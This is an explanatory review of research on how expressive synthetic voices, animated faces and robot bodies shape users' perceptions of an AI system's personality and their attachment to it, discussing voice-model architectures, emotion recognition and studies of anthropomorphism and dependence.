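# Expressive Voice and Embodied Form in AI Systems: Effects on Perceived Personality and User Attachment

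## What it means to make an AI feel personal through voice and body

Many AI systems now speak in emotionally expressive voices, and some have an animated face or a robot's body. Developers add these features to make the systems more natural and pleasant to use. Researchers in computing, psychology and robotics study how the features affect people's impressions of a system's personality, and whether they make people attached to it.

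Suppose a user tells an AI system, "I didn't get the job," and it replies, "I'm sorry, that's hard news to get." If the reply arrives as text, the user has to imagine the tone. A flat synthetic voice reads the same words at an even pitch and speed. A warm voice drops in pitch, slows down and pauses briefly after "sorry". A robot turns its head towards the user before saying them in the warm voice.

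Prosody is the pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and voice quality of speech, as distinct from its words, and it can make the same sentence sound flat or warm. Synthetic speech whose prosody and wording convey emotion is called affective speech. Embodiment means giving an AI a visible or physical form. An animated character on a screen counts, although roboticists often keep the phrase "physical embodiment" for machines that share a room with the user. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper on social robots, that people often read a robot's movements as intentional and credit it with emotions, competence or authority. Social presence is the sense of being with someone else during an interaction, and designers hope to increase it by giving a robot a warm voice and a head that turns.

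### Adapting to a person and seeming like one

None of the four replies is personalised, at least as Andriella and colleagues use the word. They classify changes in a robot's behaviour by who starts the change and what information it is based on, and their terms apply equally well to software.

Customisation is a change the user makes, such as picking a voice in a settings menu or choosing speech over text, and it stands until the user alters it. Adaptation is a change the system makes in response to its surroundings or to what suits people in general. A robot adapts when it lowers its voice in a noisy room or, to use one of the paper's own examples, turns to face a speaker. The robot in the job story would have turned towards anyone who spoke.

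Personalisation also requires the system to infer things about one particular person, store them in a description called a user model, and revise that description as it learns more. A system that had recorded the two earlier rejections and inferred that this user prefers practical advice to sympathy could personalise its reply even in plain text.

Andriella and colleagues treat the three as regions on a continuum, since one robot may do all of them in a single conversation. They also observe that a user model takes time to build, so a short encounter offers little beyond adaptation. People who call a robot "personal" after ten minutes with it in a laboratory are therefore mostly reacting to something other than personalisation.

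When people say an AI feels personal, they are often reacting to humanlike presentation, meaning a voice, face, body or wording that makes the system seem like a person. A system can have this without adapting to the user, as a warm recorded voice does, or adapt closely without it, as a music service does when it learns a listener's taste.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) argues that the same model can feel like a tool in one interface and an entity in another, with no change in what it is able to do. Borges built an agent called Liv on Anthropic's language model Claude, gave it a name, an avatar and a phone number, and put it into group chats with his friends. He derived its personality from his own messages and sense of humour. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photograph of her baby. She had not set Liv up, and its personality was not based on hers,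 yet she expected from it what she would have expected from a person in the group. Borges knew how Liv worked and still wrote, "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." The evidence is one builder's record of two months and twelve interviews, so it illustrates the effect but does not measure how common it is.

The research examines whether expressive voice and embodied form make a system feel personal and so deepen people's connection with it. This claim has two steps, and either can fail. A lively voice might make a system more likeable without anyone missing it a month later. Or people might bond with a system for reasons that have little to do with its voice, such as its memory of what they told it last week. These effects are hard to separate in commercial products because a company can ship a warmer voice and a better memory together. If users then grow fonder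 of the product, their fondness alone doesn't show which change caused it.

### From liking to dependence

Several similar-sounding terms in this field describe quite different degrees of involvement. The mildest is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or a mind to something that is not human. It is the user's response to the humanlike presentation that the designer supplies. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, note that psychologists divide the mind people perceive in a machine into experience, the capacity to feel, and agency, the capacity to think and act. A user can attribute one without the other, for example by thinking a navigation system is clever at planning without believing that it minds being ignored.

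A parasocial relationship is a person's one-sided bond with a figure who does not know that person exists. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how audiences felt about radio and television personalities. AURA Lab's *Parasocial Interaction* gives the example of a viewer who talks back to a news anchor, misses the anchor during holidays and may grieve when the anchor retires. Horton and Wohl distinguished parasocial interaction, which happens during the programme, from the parasocial relationship, which persists between programmes.

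Whether the concept fits AI is open to dispute because a chatbot, unlike a news anchor, answers the user and can ask how an interview went. Borges and Gill acknowledge an earlier review's warning that researchers may read too much mutuality into such exchanges, and they keep the term, arguing that the system, however responsive, has no inner life with which to return the feeling. That seems a fair use as long as it doesn't obscure how much the replies change the experience.

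Attachment is stronger and more specific: a lasting emotional bond marked by seeking closeness, turning to the other for comfort and distress at separation. Psychologists developed the theory to explain infants' ties to their caregivers and later extended it to adults. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers, and the rejected job applicant can illustrate them all:

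- Proximity maintenance: she keeps the app open through the working day because she likes having it near.
- Safe haven: when the rejection arrives, she turns to the AI for comfort.
- Secure base: having its support makes her bolder about applying elsewhere.
- Separation distress: if an update changes its character, she grieves and wants the old one back.

De Freitas argues that users of companion AI, meaning products designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, show all four. He rates the evidence for the secure base as the most tentative.

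Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the AI and being distressed without it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured it by questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. They separately measured problematic use, which is excessive and compulsive use that damages a person's physical, mental or social well-being. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone might feel a strong need for a chatbot they talk to for only ten minutes a day.

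None of this means that strong liking is harmful. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can be beneficial, and that the aim should be to prevent companies from engineering or destabilising it. Fang and colleagues draw a parallel with video games, where intensely involved players have shown better psychosocial outcomes than lonely players who play more casually. Time spent and enthusiasm alone are poor evidence of harm.

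It is harder to say where the trouble starts. When people use AI to make decisions, researchers have a fairly clear test for relying on it too much: the system was wrong and the person went along with it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, observe that emotional support has no equivalent, since nobody can state how many units of comfort are too many. They therefore look at the quality of the reliance. Turning to an AI for comfort is ordinary reliance, and it becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. Harm is a further matter, which they code separately. (OpenAI uses the similar phrase "emotional reliance" for the safety category that covers unhealthy dependence on a model, so the word carries a worse meaning in its documents than in theirs.)

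Nguyen and colleagues applied the scheme to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika, excluding transcripts that were purely role-played stories. They found behaviours linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' individual turns. They found visible harm in 10.5% of the conversations. Signs of reliance were so much more common than visible harm that they can't all be treated as injuries. The harm figure could well be too low, however, because coders could see only what appeared in the chat, and a user who stopped calling her friends may never have mentioned it. People with painful transcripts may also have chosen not to donate them.

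### From typed text to continuous speech

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. It had no voice or face, and exchanged typed messages with its users. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looked for a keyword, cut the sentence up around it and put the pieces into a template, so "I am" followed by any phrase could become "How long have you been" followed by the same phrase. He gave it the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist may plausibly know nothing about the world. He wrote that users' belief that the machine had background knowledge and insight was "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

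In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 MIT technical report, Picard named a field for "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". One of her scenarios was a computer piano teacher that notices a pupil's frustration and slows the lesson down, an example more about adapting to a person than seeming like one. Picard (2010) recalled in *Affective Computing* that people had once found the idea ludicrous. Around 2000, researchers were building embodied conversational agents, on-screen characters that combined speech with gesture, gaze and facial expression. The phone and home assistants of the 2010s mostly had a voice but no face. In 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a single model that could take in and produce audio. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* that some early testers used language suggesting a bond, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these instances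 appeared benign but needed longer study. The speech models announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) listen and speak at the same time, and can murmur "mhmm" while the user talks. By then more than 150 million people a week were speaking to ChatGPT, including those using dictation. OpenAI listed emotional reliance among the areas it tested for safety.

### How to read the evidence

The trial by Fang and colleagues is a useful example because it contains both strong and weak evidence. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

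Participants were randomly assigned to the nine groups, so lonely people, talkative people and people fond of gadgets should be spread roughly evenly among them. If the engaging-voice group differs from the text group at the end of the month by more than chance would produce, the condition is the likely cause.

Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. Heavier users finished the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but because of this self-selection, the trial can't show that talking more was the cause. It may have been, but people heading into a lonely month may also have talked more, or something like a lost job may have increased both the loneliness and the talking. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but they couldn't adjust for factors they hadn't measured. A single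 trial can therefore produce a causal finding about voice but only a correlation about hours of use, and news reports can easily confuse the two.

Self-selection is more severe in surveys of current companion app users, because most people who disliked the apps have quit and are not surveyed.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants but had no group without a chatbot. As they acknowledge, they therefore could not tell whether an average fall in loneliness over the month came from the chatbot or from something else, such as the season. Their instructions for the engaging voice also changed both its wording and its intonation, so it is unknown how much of any difference between the two voices came from prosody.

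Most outcomes in this field are self-reported on questionnaires. There is hardly any other way to find out whether someone feels lonely, but people may play down a need that embarrasses them, and two people who feel the same may choose different scores. Participants in the trial averaged 1.45 out of 5 on emotional dependence at the first measurement, after a week of use, so most of them were near the bottom of the scale. With almost a thousand participants, even a small shift from there can be statistically reliable. Usage records don't depend on candour because they log what people did, but researchers then have to guess how those people felt.

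A study's length determines whether it can measure attachment as well as first impressions. Ten minutes is enough to learn whether a voice seems kind or a robot seems present, but not to show attachment, which is lasting by definition and often becomes visible only when someone comes back for comfort or loses the thing they are attached to. First impressions can also mislead in either direction. Hwang and colleagues had 110 users of AI companions talk once a week, for four weeks, to a plain chatbot built for the study. At first the participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. A single session would have shown only the initial difference. However, participants' opinions of their own companions strongly predicted their opinions of the new chatbot, so people without a companion might have taken much longer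 to warm to it, or might never have done so.

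## How systems are given an expressive voice and a body

Voice systems differ in whether the user's tone reaches the part of the system that chooses the reply. Suppose someone asks a voice assistant to book a table for eight o'clock, and it replies that the restaurant has nothing before half past ten. The user says "That's fine" in a flat voice, dragging out the second word. A friend would know at once that it isn't fine, but the assistant can detect this only if the part that chooses the reply receives the tone.

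### The path of a sarcastic remark

A cascaded voice system links three programs that pass text from one to the next. A speech recogniser turns speech into words, a language model (a program trained to predict what comes next in a text) writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI now describes its responses as slow and stilted.

In the restaurant example, the recogniser outputs "That's fine." An ordinary transcript doesn't record the flat pitch or the long vowel, so the language model treats the reply as a plain acceptance and books the table. It might still infer some irritation from the booking time, since few people want dinner two and a half hours late, but it can't infer any from the voice. A similar problem arises when the system speaks, because the synthesiser must work out how to say a sentence from the words alone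 unless the language model also sends instructions for delivery.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no transcript in between. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that such models responded faster and kept details that transcription had lost. If a user accepts a late time with a long, flat "fine", the model receives the tone as well as the word and could answer, "That's rather late. Shall I try somewhere else?" But the model must also have learned that "fine" said this way usually means annoyance, and it may not have.

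Advanced Voice Mode also kept the rigid turn-taking of text chat. A small separate program, the turn detector, used silence to detect when the user had finished speaking. It could trigger a reply too early and cut the user off, or too late and make the system feel sluggish. Sarcasm is especially affected because it depends so much on timing. If a user pauses to sigh between "That's" and "fine", the assistant may start talking before the user finishes.

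GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it processes incoming sound continuously while it generates its own. The audio does not pass through a turn detector. Instead, the model selects an action many times a second, such as speaking, staying quiet, interrupting or calling another program. If the user groans while the assistant is speaking, the model can break off or wait for the groan to pass.

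Some voice systems murmur "mhmm" while the user is talking, which linguists call a backchannel. Backchannels make a system seem attentive, but a cheerful "mhmm" during a sarcastic "that's fine" would show that it had missed the sarcasm. A turn-based system can't make this mistake because it waits for the user to finish speaking.

GPT-Live's conversational model is built for speed, so when a question needs a web search or long reasoning, it passes the task to a stronger model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking until the result comes back. To shorten the wait, Uberti and Malkani's team designed the system to open a session with the stronger model as soon as the call begins and load the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a version for outside developers in which delegated tasks go to a text model, such as GPT-6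 Astra or one from another company.

Tone could therefore be lost a second time. If the voice model sends its partner model "book the half past ten table", the sarcasm is gone, whereas "the user sounds unhappy about the time" would preserve it. Uberti and Malkani describe sending the conversation's context across, but do not say whether it includes how the user sounded.

The new design seems to make conversation more pleasant. Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Speak, a language-learning company, found in an early evaluation that the model interrupted learners almost 80% less than turn-based systems. OpenAI published both results, and The Batch notes that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its predecessor, not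 with rival products.

Delegation also made the assistant far more capable, so the July release combined a livelier manner with better answers. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting answered 75.2% of questions correctly, compared with 0.7% for Advanced Voice Mode.

The assistant's murmurs may be hard to study from transcripts. Other parts of ChatGPT still need a conversation divided into messages, so a server infers whose turn it was to speak and writes out the turns. Uberti and Malkani explain that a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant should not necessarily become its own message. A researcher reading such a transcript could therefore miss some of the behaviour most likely to make the system feel present.

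Other developers had these ideas before OpenAI. In 2024, the French laboratory Kyutai presented Moshi as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model, and in January 2026 Nvidia released PersonaPlex, an open-weights model built on Moshi. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni joined a "thinker" that generates text to a "talker" that generates speech, and Alibaba trained them as one system. Older designs persist. Microsoft, for example, lists several kinds of turn detection among the features of its voice interface for developers. OpenAI opened GPT-Live's successor, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on 19 November, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

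### Turning sound into something a model can predict

A language model predicts the next token, an item from a fixed vocabulary that is usually a word or a piece of one. A digital recording is instead a list of measurements of a sound wave, often 24,000 for each second of speech. Predicting them one at a time through a ten-minute conversation would require more than 14 million predictions.

Many speech models get around this with a neural audio codec, a pair of networks that compress sound and restore it. The first network, the encoder, reduces each slice of sound, lasting a few hundredths of a second, to a short list of numbers. The codec compares that list with a table of typical lists learned in training and keeps only the row number of the closest match, which is called an audio token. Codecs often use several tables in succession, each coding the error left by the one before. The second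 network, the decoder, turns the row numbers back into sound. The speech model can then learn which audio tokens tend to follow which, much as a text model does with words.

Encoding speech this way preserves tone. If each slice lasts 80 milliseconds, a clipped "fine" of 240 milliseconds fills three slices, while a sarcastic one of 640 milliseconds fills eight. A falling pitch also matches different rows from a level one. In a transcript, both would be the same word. Some detail is still lost because each slice is rounded to the nearest row in the table.

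Some systems feed the encoder's lists of numbers straight into a larger model without rounding them. HuBERT, a speech model that many emotion recognisers build on, learned to produce such lists by training to predict the missing units in hidden stretches of audio. OpenAI has not disclosed which representation GPT-Live uses.

### Directing the emotion in a synthetic voice

The simplest way to control the emotion in synthetic speech is with a style label. Developers train a synthesiser on recordings that people have tagged with emotions such as "cheerful" or "sad", then supply the tag they want along with the text. Labels are predictable but coarse, since "sad" can mean either sobbing or quiet resignation.

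A developer can give a system a short recording to convey qualities that a label leaves out. The system then generates new speech that resembles the recording in voice and sometimes in manner. OpenAI offers developers custom voices made from either a recording or a written description of age, accent, pitch and texture. ChatGPT itself uses only nine predefined voices.

Developers now use written instructions to specify much of what they once specified with labels. The starter template in *Prompting GPT-Live*, OpenAI's guide for developers, instructs the assistant to speak "warmly and naturally, at an unhurried pace" and to briefly acknowledge a user's frustration. The developer also writes a policy for backchannels (small reactions such as "mm-hm"), which can range from none to very frequent. One sample character, a fitness coach, should aim for eight to twelve in half a minute. Another, a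 friend listening to a funny story, should begin with "a little involuntary giggle". A patient fractions tutor should keep its "mm-hm" neutral about whether the answer is right, since a pupil could easily hear it as a yes.

Such instructions change more than speed or volume. OpenAI's guide to an earlier speech model distinguishes playing a recording faster from speaking faster, and recommends written directions when adjusting playback speed alone doesn't fix the delivery. But the model may follow instructions imperfectly. For example, GPT-Live may keep talking briefly after a user interrupts, even if the developer has asked it to stop immediately.

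Developers can also shape a voice through preference training. People listen to two versions of a reply and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more speech like the chosen versions. The developer doesn't need labels that define "warm", because the raters' choices define it. However, those choices reflect only first impressions. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists data from users and human trainers among the training material but does not describe how the company trained the voices' delivery.

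Models also pick up speech habits that nobody asked for. People tend to slow down when they want to be polite, and Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI voices follow social nuances?*, tested whether synthetic voices do the same. They had 22 voices, 11 from Google's AI Studio and 11 from OpenAI, each read the same 105-word script 20 times, for a total of 440 recordings. Each voice was told to read "politely and formally" ten times and "casually and informally" ten times, and neither instruction mentioned speed.

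All 22 voices were slower on average in the polite readings than in the casual ones. The difference was statistically significant for every Google voice and for 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices. Google's voices took about 46 seconds to read the polite script and 36 to read the casual one, a slowdown of roughly a quarter. OpenAI's voices took about 35 seconds for the polite script and 33 for the casual one.

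Rabin and colleagues suggest that AI may apply the rule more strongly than people do, because most of the effect sizes were larger than the one from a parallel study of human speakers. That seems right for Google but doubtful for OpenAI, whose voices slowed by about 8%, close to the human speakers' figure of about 6%. An effect size divides the difference by how much the readings vary, and most of OpenAI's voices varied very little between takes, so even a small change of pace produced a large effect size.

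In a second study, 195 people each heard one polite and one casual recording in the same voice and judged which was which. They were right 83% of the time for Google and 68% for OpenAI, where guessing would give 50%. Only two of the five OpenAI voices tested beat chance individually. The recordings could also have differed in pitch and intonation, which Rabin and colleagues did not measure, so listeners may have relied on something other than speed. Still, the study shows that a developer who types "be polite" gets several vocal habits, some of which they may never have considered. Rabin and colleagues think the models learned the link from human speech in their training data and do not understand politeness.

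### Guessing the user's feelings from speech

An expressive voice is of limited use if its tone is inappropriate, so some systems also try to estimate how the user feels. A speech emotion recogniser is usually a classifier trained on recordings that people have labelled with an emotion. It learns to link the labels to patterns in pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality. Given a new recording, it produces a probability for each emotion on its list. It can detect only how someone sounds, and a furious person may sound calm. The training recordings also often contain emotions performed by actors.

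Jeong, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Mood Behind Words*, added a speech emotion recogniser to a cascaded system in virtual reality. The user wears a headset, faces a humanlike avatar and holds down a key to speak. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the recording, while the recogniser, which is based on HuBERT, labels it happy, sad, angry or neutral. The system puts the label in front of the transcript and sends both to a language model, GPT-4.1, with instructions never to ignore the label. If a user says "I ate lunch today" and the label is "sad", the model should answer with something like "You sound a bit down. Did something go wrong during lunch?"

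The pipeline thus restores a little of the lost tone by adding one of four emotion labels to the text. Sarcasm is not one of them, so a sarcastic "That's fine" might be labeled "angry" or "neutral".

Thirty undergraduates in Korea tried the avatar with and without the labels. In each condition they spoke 12 scripted sentences, acting out an assigned happy, sad or angry mood, and heard one reply to each sentence. Nine of the sentences were emotionally neutral, such as a remark that heavy rain was due tomorrow, so their wording revealed little about the mood. The avatar looked and sounded the same in both conditions.

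The students rated the version with labels higher on rapport (4.80 against 3.81 out of 7) and human-likeness (4.53 against 3.75), and 28 of the 30 said they would rather use it in future. However, they found the version without labels slightly more interesting and attractive. Replies took about three seconds.

It is less clear how much of this came from reading the voice. The labelled version was instructed to respond to the user's emotion, while the other was instructed to show empathy only if the words were emotional. The sentences were mostly neutral, so the labelled version sympathised while the other talked about the weather. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer baseline would include an agent that looks for emotion in the text. The participants had also just acted the emotion themselves, so they knew which reply would count as good.

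The recognition figures need even more caution, because the software knew which emotion the student was supposed to be acting. An ordinary product would not have that information. The software checked only whether the probability of that emotion exceeded 25%, and answered "neutral" if it did not. It recognised 92.2% of happy utterances and 95.4% of sad ones, but only 19.3% of angry ones. Jeong and colleagues attribute the low figure for anger to language, because the recogniser had learned from English speech and Korean speakers express anger differently.

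If the model gave a happy sentence a 30% chance of being happy and a 60% chance of being sad, a normal recogniser would label it "sad", but this one would label it "happy", which counted as a success. The only error it could make was to miss an emotion, never to mistake it for another. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a stranger's voice, and the low score is worse than it looks because the model gave anger a probability of 25% or less in about four out of five angry utterances. The same kind of model was right 67.62% of the time on a standard benchmark, which is probably a better guide to what it can do, at least in English.

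An error of this sort in the recogniser can also distort the reply. The language model receives only a label, with no indication of how confident the guess was, and is instructed to treat it as the main evidence of how the user feels. A tired person labelled "angry" would get a soothing reply to a complaint they had not made. Jeong and colleagues propose passing on a measure of confidence in future versions, which seems an obvious improvement. Speech-to-speech models avoid the crude label, but their mistakes are harder to inspect because the guess about the user's mood never appears as a word that someone could check.

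### Driving a face and a body

Software can also animate a face from speech. The most precise methods identify the sounds and match each to a mouth shape, such as closed lips for "m" or rounded lips for "oo". Animators usually use blendshapes, which are stored distortions of the face, such as an open jaw or a raised brow, that software mixes in varying amounts. Microsoft's voice interface can supply blendshapes and a video avatar along with the audio.

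Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, describe a much simpler method that can look convincing enough. Their program, Deskmate, puts an animated character in front of an existing voice service, so researchers can add or remove a face without changing the AI behind it. It captures the sound the service plays, but has no access to the user's microphone, makes no transcript and doesn't identify speech sounds.

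It works from the shape of the sound wave. For each brief window of audio it calculates several quantities, including these:

- The average strength of frequencies between 120 and 4,200 hertz, which it treats as the range of the voice.
- The root mean square, a measure of overall loudness. The program squares the readings, averages them and takes the square root.
- The peak, which is the single largest reading.
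- The transient, which registers a sudden rise.

Two sounds can have the same loudness, measured as root mean square, but different peaks. Readings of 2, 2, 2 and 2, which might come from a steady vowel, have a root mean square of 2 and a peak of 2. Readings of 0, 0, 0 and 4, which might come from a click or a hard consonant, have the same root mean square but a peak of 4.

Deskmate detects whether the AI is speaking by comparing the sound level with a threshold that follows the background noise. It then reduces the measurements to seven values: whether speech is in progress, volume, energy, intensity, how far the mouth is open, the mouth's shape, and an expression. It smooths the mouth opening so that the jaw doesn't jump. A separate drawing program turns the seven values into a 3D figure, a 2D figure or a simple web graphic. Because the animation doesn't depend on the words, the same code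 worked with ChatGPT and Grok.

The character's expression can be neutral, happy, thinking, surprised or concerned, and it too depends on the rhythm and force of the sound, a method Hamada and Gu call a heuristic. If the AI suddenly raises its voice, the character might look surprised whether the news is a lottery win or a death. Gaze and blinking run independently of the audio. Deskmate never receives the sarcastic "that's fine", so any concern on the character's face is a response to the AI's own voice, although a user could easily take it as a response to them. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested how people react.

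A robot can use the same signals to move a mouth or light up a panel, but a physical body adds channels, such as gaze, that a screen character lacks or can only imitate. A character on a screen can look outwards, while a robot can turn to one of three people at a table, and everyone can see whom it has chosen. To do this, it has to find the faces with a camera, judge who is speaking and move its head in time. Gestures also depend on timing, since a nod that comes a second late may make the robot seem to agree with the wrong sentence. Motors need time to start, so the robot's software often has to plan a movement before the matching word is spoken.

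Touch has no real counterpart on a screen. Sensors under a robot's shell can register a pat or a squeeze, and the robot can respond by leaning in or making a sound. If the robot touches the person, it also needs limits on force. Unlike a voice from a loudspeaker, a robot on wheels can move closer to a person to hear better or to seem friendly, but it can easily come too close.

### Which parts adapt to the user

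Most of this machinery behaves the same way towards everyone. The table below sorts it using the earlier distinction between customisation, adaptation and personalisation.

| Part of the system | What changes it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of voice in ChatGPT | The user picks from nine | Customisation |
| Warmth, pace and character | The developer's written instructions | None, unless the developer writes them for one user |
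| Waiting, yielding and "mhmm" | What the user is doing at that moment | Adaptation |
| Sympathetic wording in the VR study | A guess at the emotion in the last sentence | Adaptation |
| Deskmate's mouth and expression | The sound of the AI's own voice | None towards the user |
| A robot turning its head | Where the speaker is | Adaptation |
| Memory of earlier conversations | What this user has said before | Personalisation |

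The VR agent is the easiest to misjudge, because one student felt that it "understood my situation" even though it processed each sentence separately and had no information about her beyond a transcript and a one-word label. To recognise that a particular user always says "that's fine" when it isn't, the system would need a record of how she has spoken before, which the recogniser didn't keep.

Memory is the only clearly personal item in the table, and both ChatGPT Voice and the text version support it. Voice and memory may soon be harder to separate. The Batch cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI plans a screenless speaker for early 2027. The speaker would operate entirely through GPT-Live and learn more about its owner over time.

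## Theories of why people bond with speaking and embodied machines

Users might grow fond of a machine with a warm voice because people respond to any warm voice, because they come to believe that someone is there, or because they feel looked after. These explanations lead to different predictions about who will bond with a machine and how long the bond will last. Other theories imply that a voice or a body will often hinder bonding.

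### Social habits without belief

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Participants still followed the social rules. The researchers called their account "computers are social actors". *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) states that people behave as if computers deserve human treatment even though they know computers don't.

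The proposed mechanism is an ancient habit of reacting socially to anything that acts like a person. For most of human history, anything that talked, praised or took turns was a person, so people did not need to check before reacting. A computer can set off the same reactions with cues such as language, a voice, a face, signs of emotion or a role that people usually fill, such as teaching. More cues should produce a stronger response. Nass and Moon argued in 2000 that anthropomorphism could not explain the results, because experienced computer users showed the effects too and denied that they were treating the machine socially.

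The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly to the teacher's face than to a third party. In the original 1994 study, a computer taught students some facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students who then rated it on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in the next room gave it 4.5. The machine had no voice or face and never called itself "I".

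Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the comparison with 132 people instead of the original 20. Both groups rated the computer 5.7. A sample that size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original, though it could have missed a small one. Heyselaar concludes that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. Her result counts against Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds this way regardless of experience.

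She also suggests that people used to cloud services may have assumed the two computers shared their answers, and so been polite on both. Her participants' scores were close to those of the polite group in 1994, which fits this explanation, but they may simply have liked the tutor.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* notes the failed replication but predicts that people will still respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are still new and give richer cues than a desktop computer. This is plausible, but if the theory applies only to new technology, researchers need to specify in advance when a technology stops being new. Otherwise, no result could count against the theory.

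The teammates experiment also suggests that cues differ in strength, with a shared stake having more effect than a team label. Nass and colleagues had 56 students rank items for surviving in a desert and then discuss the list with a computer that presented the same information to everyone. Telling students that they and the machine were both on the "blue team" had no detectable effect. Telling them that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer made them feel more similar to it, think better of its information and move their rankings towards its own.

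Social habits can explain why someone thanks a voice assistant in the first minute, but they explain less well why the same person would miss that assistant a year later and refuse another with an equally warm voice.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory that people attribute minds to machines more readily in some circumstances than in others.

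One explanation is that the machine brings to mind what people know about humans. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, explains that people know most about being human, from their own experience and from watching others, and use that knowledge to reason about things they don't understand. A humanlike voice brings this knowledge to mind more easily. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, Epley reports that a voice, a name and a gender were enough to make a driverless car seem to have a mind. The car had all three at once, so the result doesn't show the effect of the voice alone.

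Another factor is the need to understand and control one's surroundings, which *Anthropomorphism of Robots* calls effectance motivation. When a satnav changes its route for no visible reason, a driver may think it has changed its mind. By this logic, people should be more likely to attribute a mind to an unpredictable system than to a predictable one.

The last factor is the desire for social connection. The theory predicts that people who lack company will look harder for it and find it in less likely places, such as machines. This prediction could easily fail, and tests of it have had mixed results.

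In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked people how lonely they were and how much they wanted company or support at that moment. Then 78 of them texted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants who had wanted more company or support attributed more humanlike qualities to the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but lonelier participants did not (0.03).

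A comparison group of 77 people played word games instead. Some of them also attributed mental states to the games, perhaps because they saw them as opponents, but their desire for company did not predict how much they did so. The desire for connection may therefore lead people to attribute mental states only to things that reply to them. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that chronic loneliness can make people distrustful, which would explain why wanting company mattered and loneliness did not.

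*Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies in adults* complicates the simple theory that people anthropomorphise to compensate for a lack of social connection. Among its 217 participants, lonelier people anthropomorphised more, but so did those with more social ties, at least when they recalled their childhoods. The theory would predict that people with many ties anthropomorphise less.

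The social-actors account and the three-factor theory differ on whether users' beliefs about a machine's mind affect how they respond to it. Banks and Li (2026) tested this in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and had each chat for 15 minutes with a Replika companion named Jackie. Beforehand, half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and half read that there was no mind or emotion behind the words. If habit alone drives social reactions, the description should make no difference.

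People who had read about a mind were somewhat more willing to think they could feel in step with Jackie, but no more likely to think that Jackie could inspire them or make them better. Banks and Li suggest that both accounts may be right about different outcomes, because feeling bonded may require a sense that the machine has a mind, while feeling improved may need only social habit.

The experiment is too weak to settle the matter. The descriptions barely changed how much mind people saw in Jackie, so it is hard to attribute the result to perceived mind. The description that gave Jackie a mind also gave it "a warm personality", while the other said that Jackie was engineered to simulate social functions, so readers may have responded to the warmth. Both groups were sceptical of Jackie as a companion, and only two of the 46 participants regularly used such a companion.

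Seeing a system as a companion may also influence how people perceive its mind. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the role a system is presented in changes which mental abilities people attribute to it. A company that markets an assistant as a friend may therefore change how people perceive its voice without altering the voice itself.

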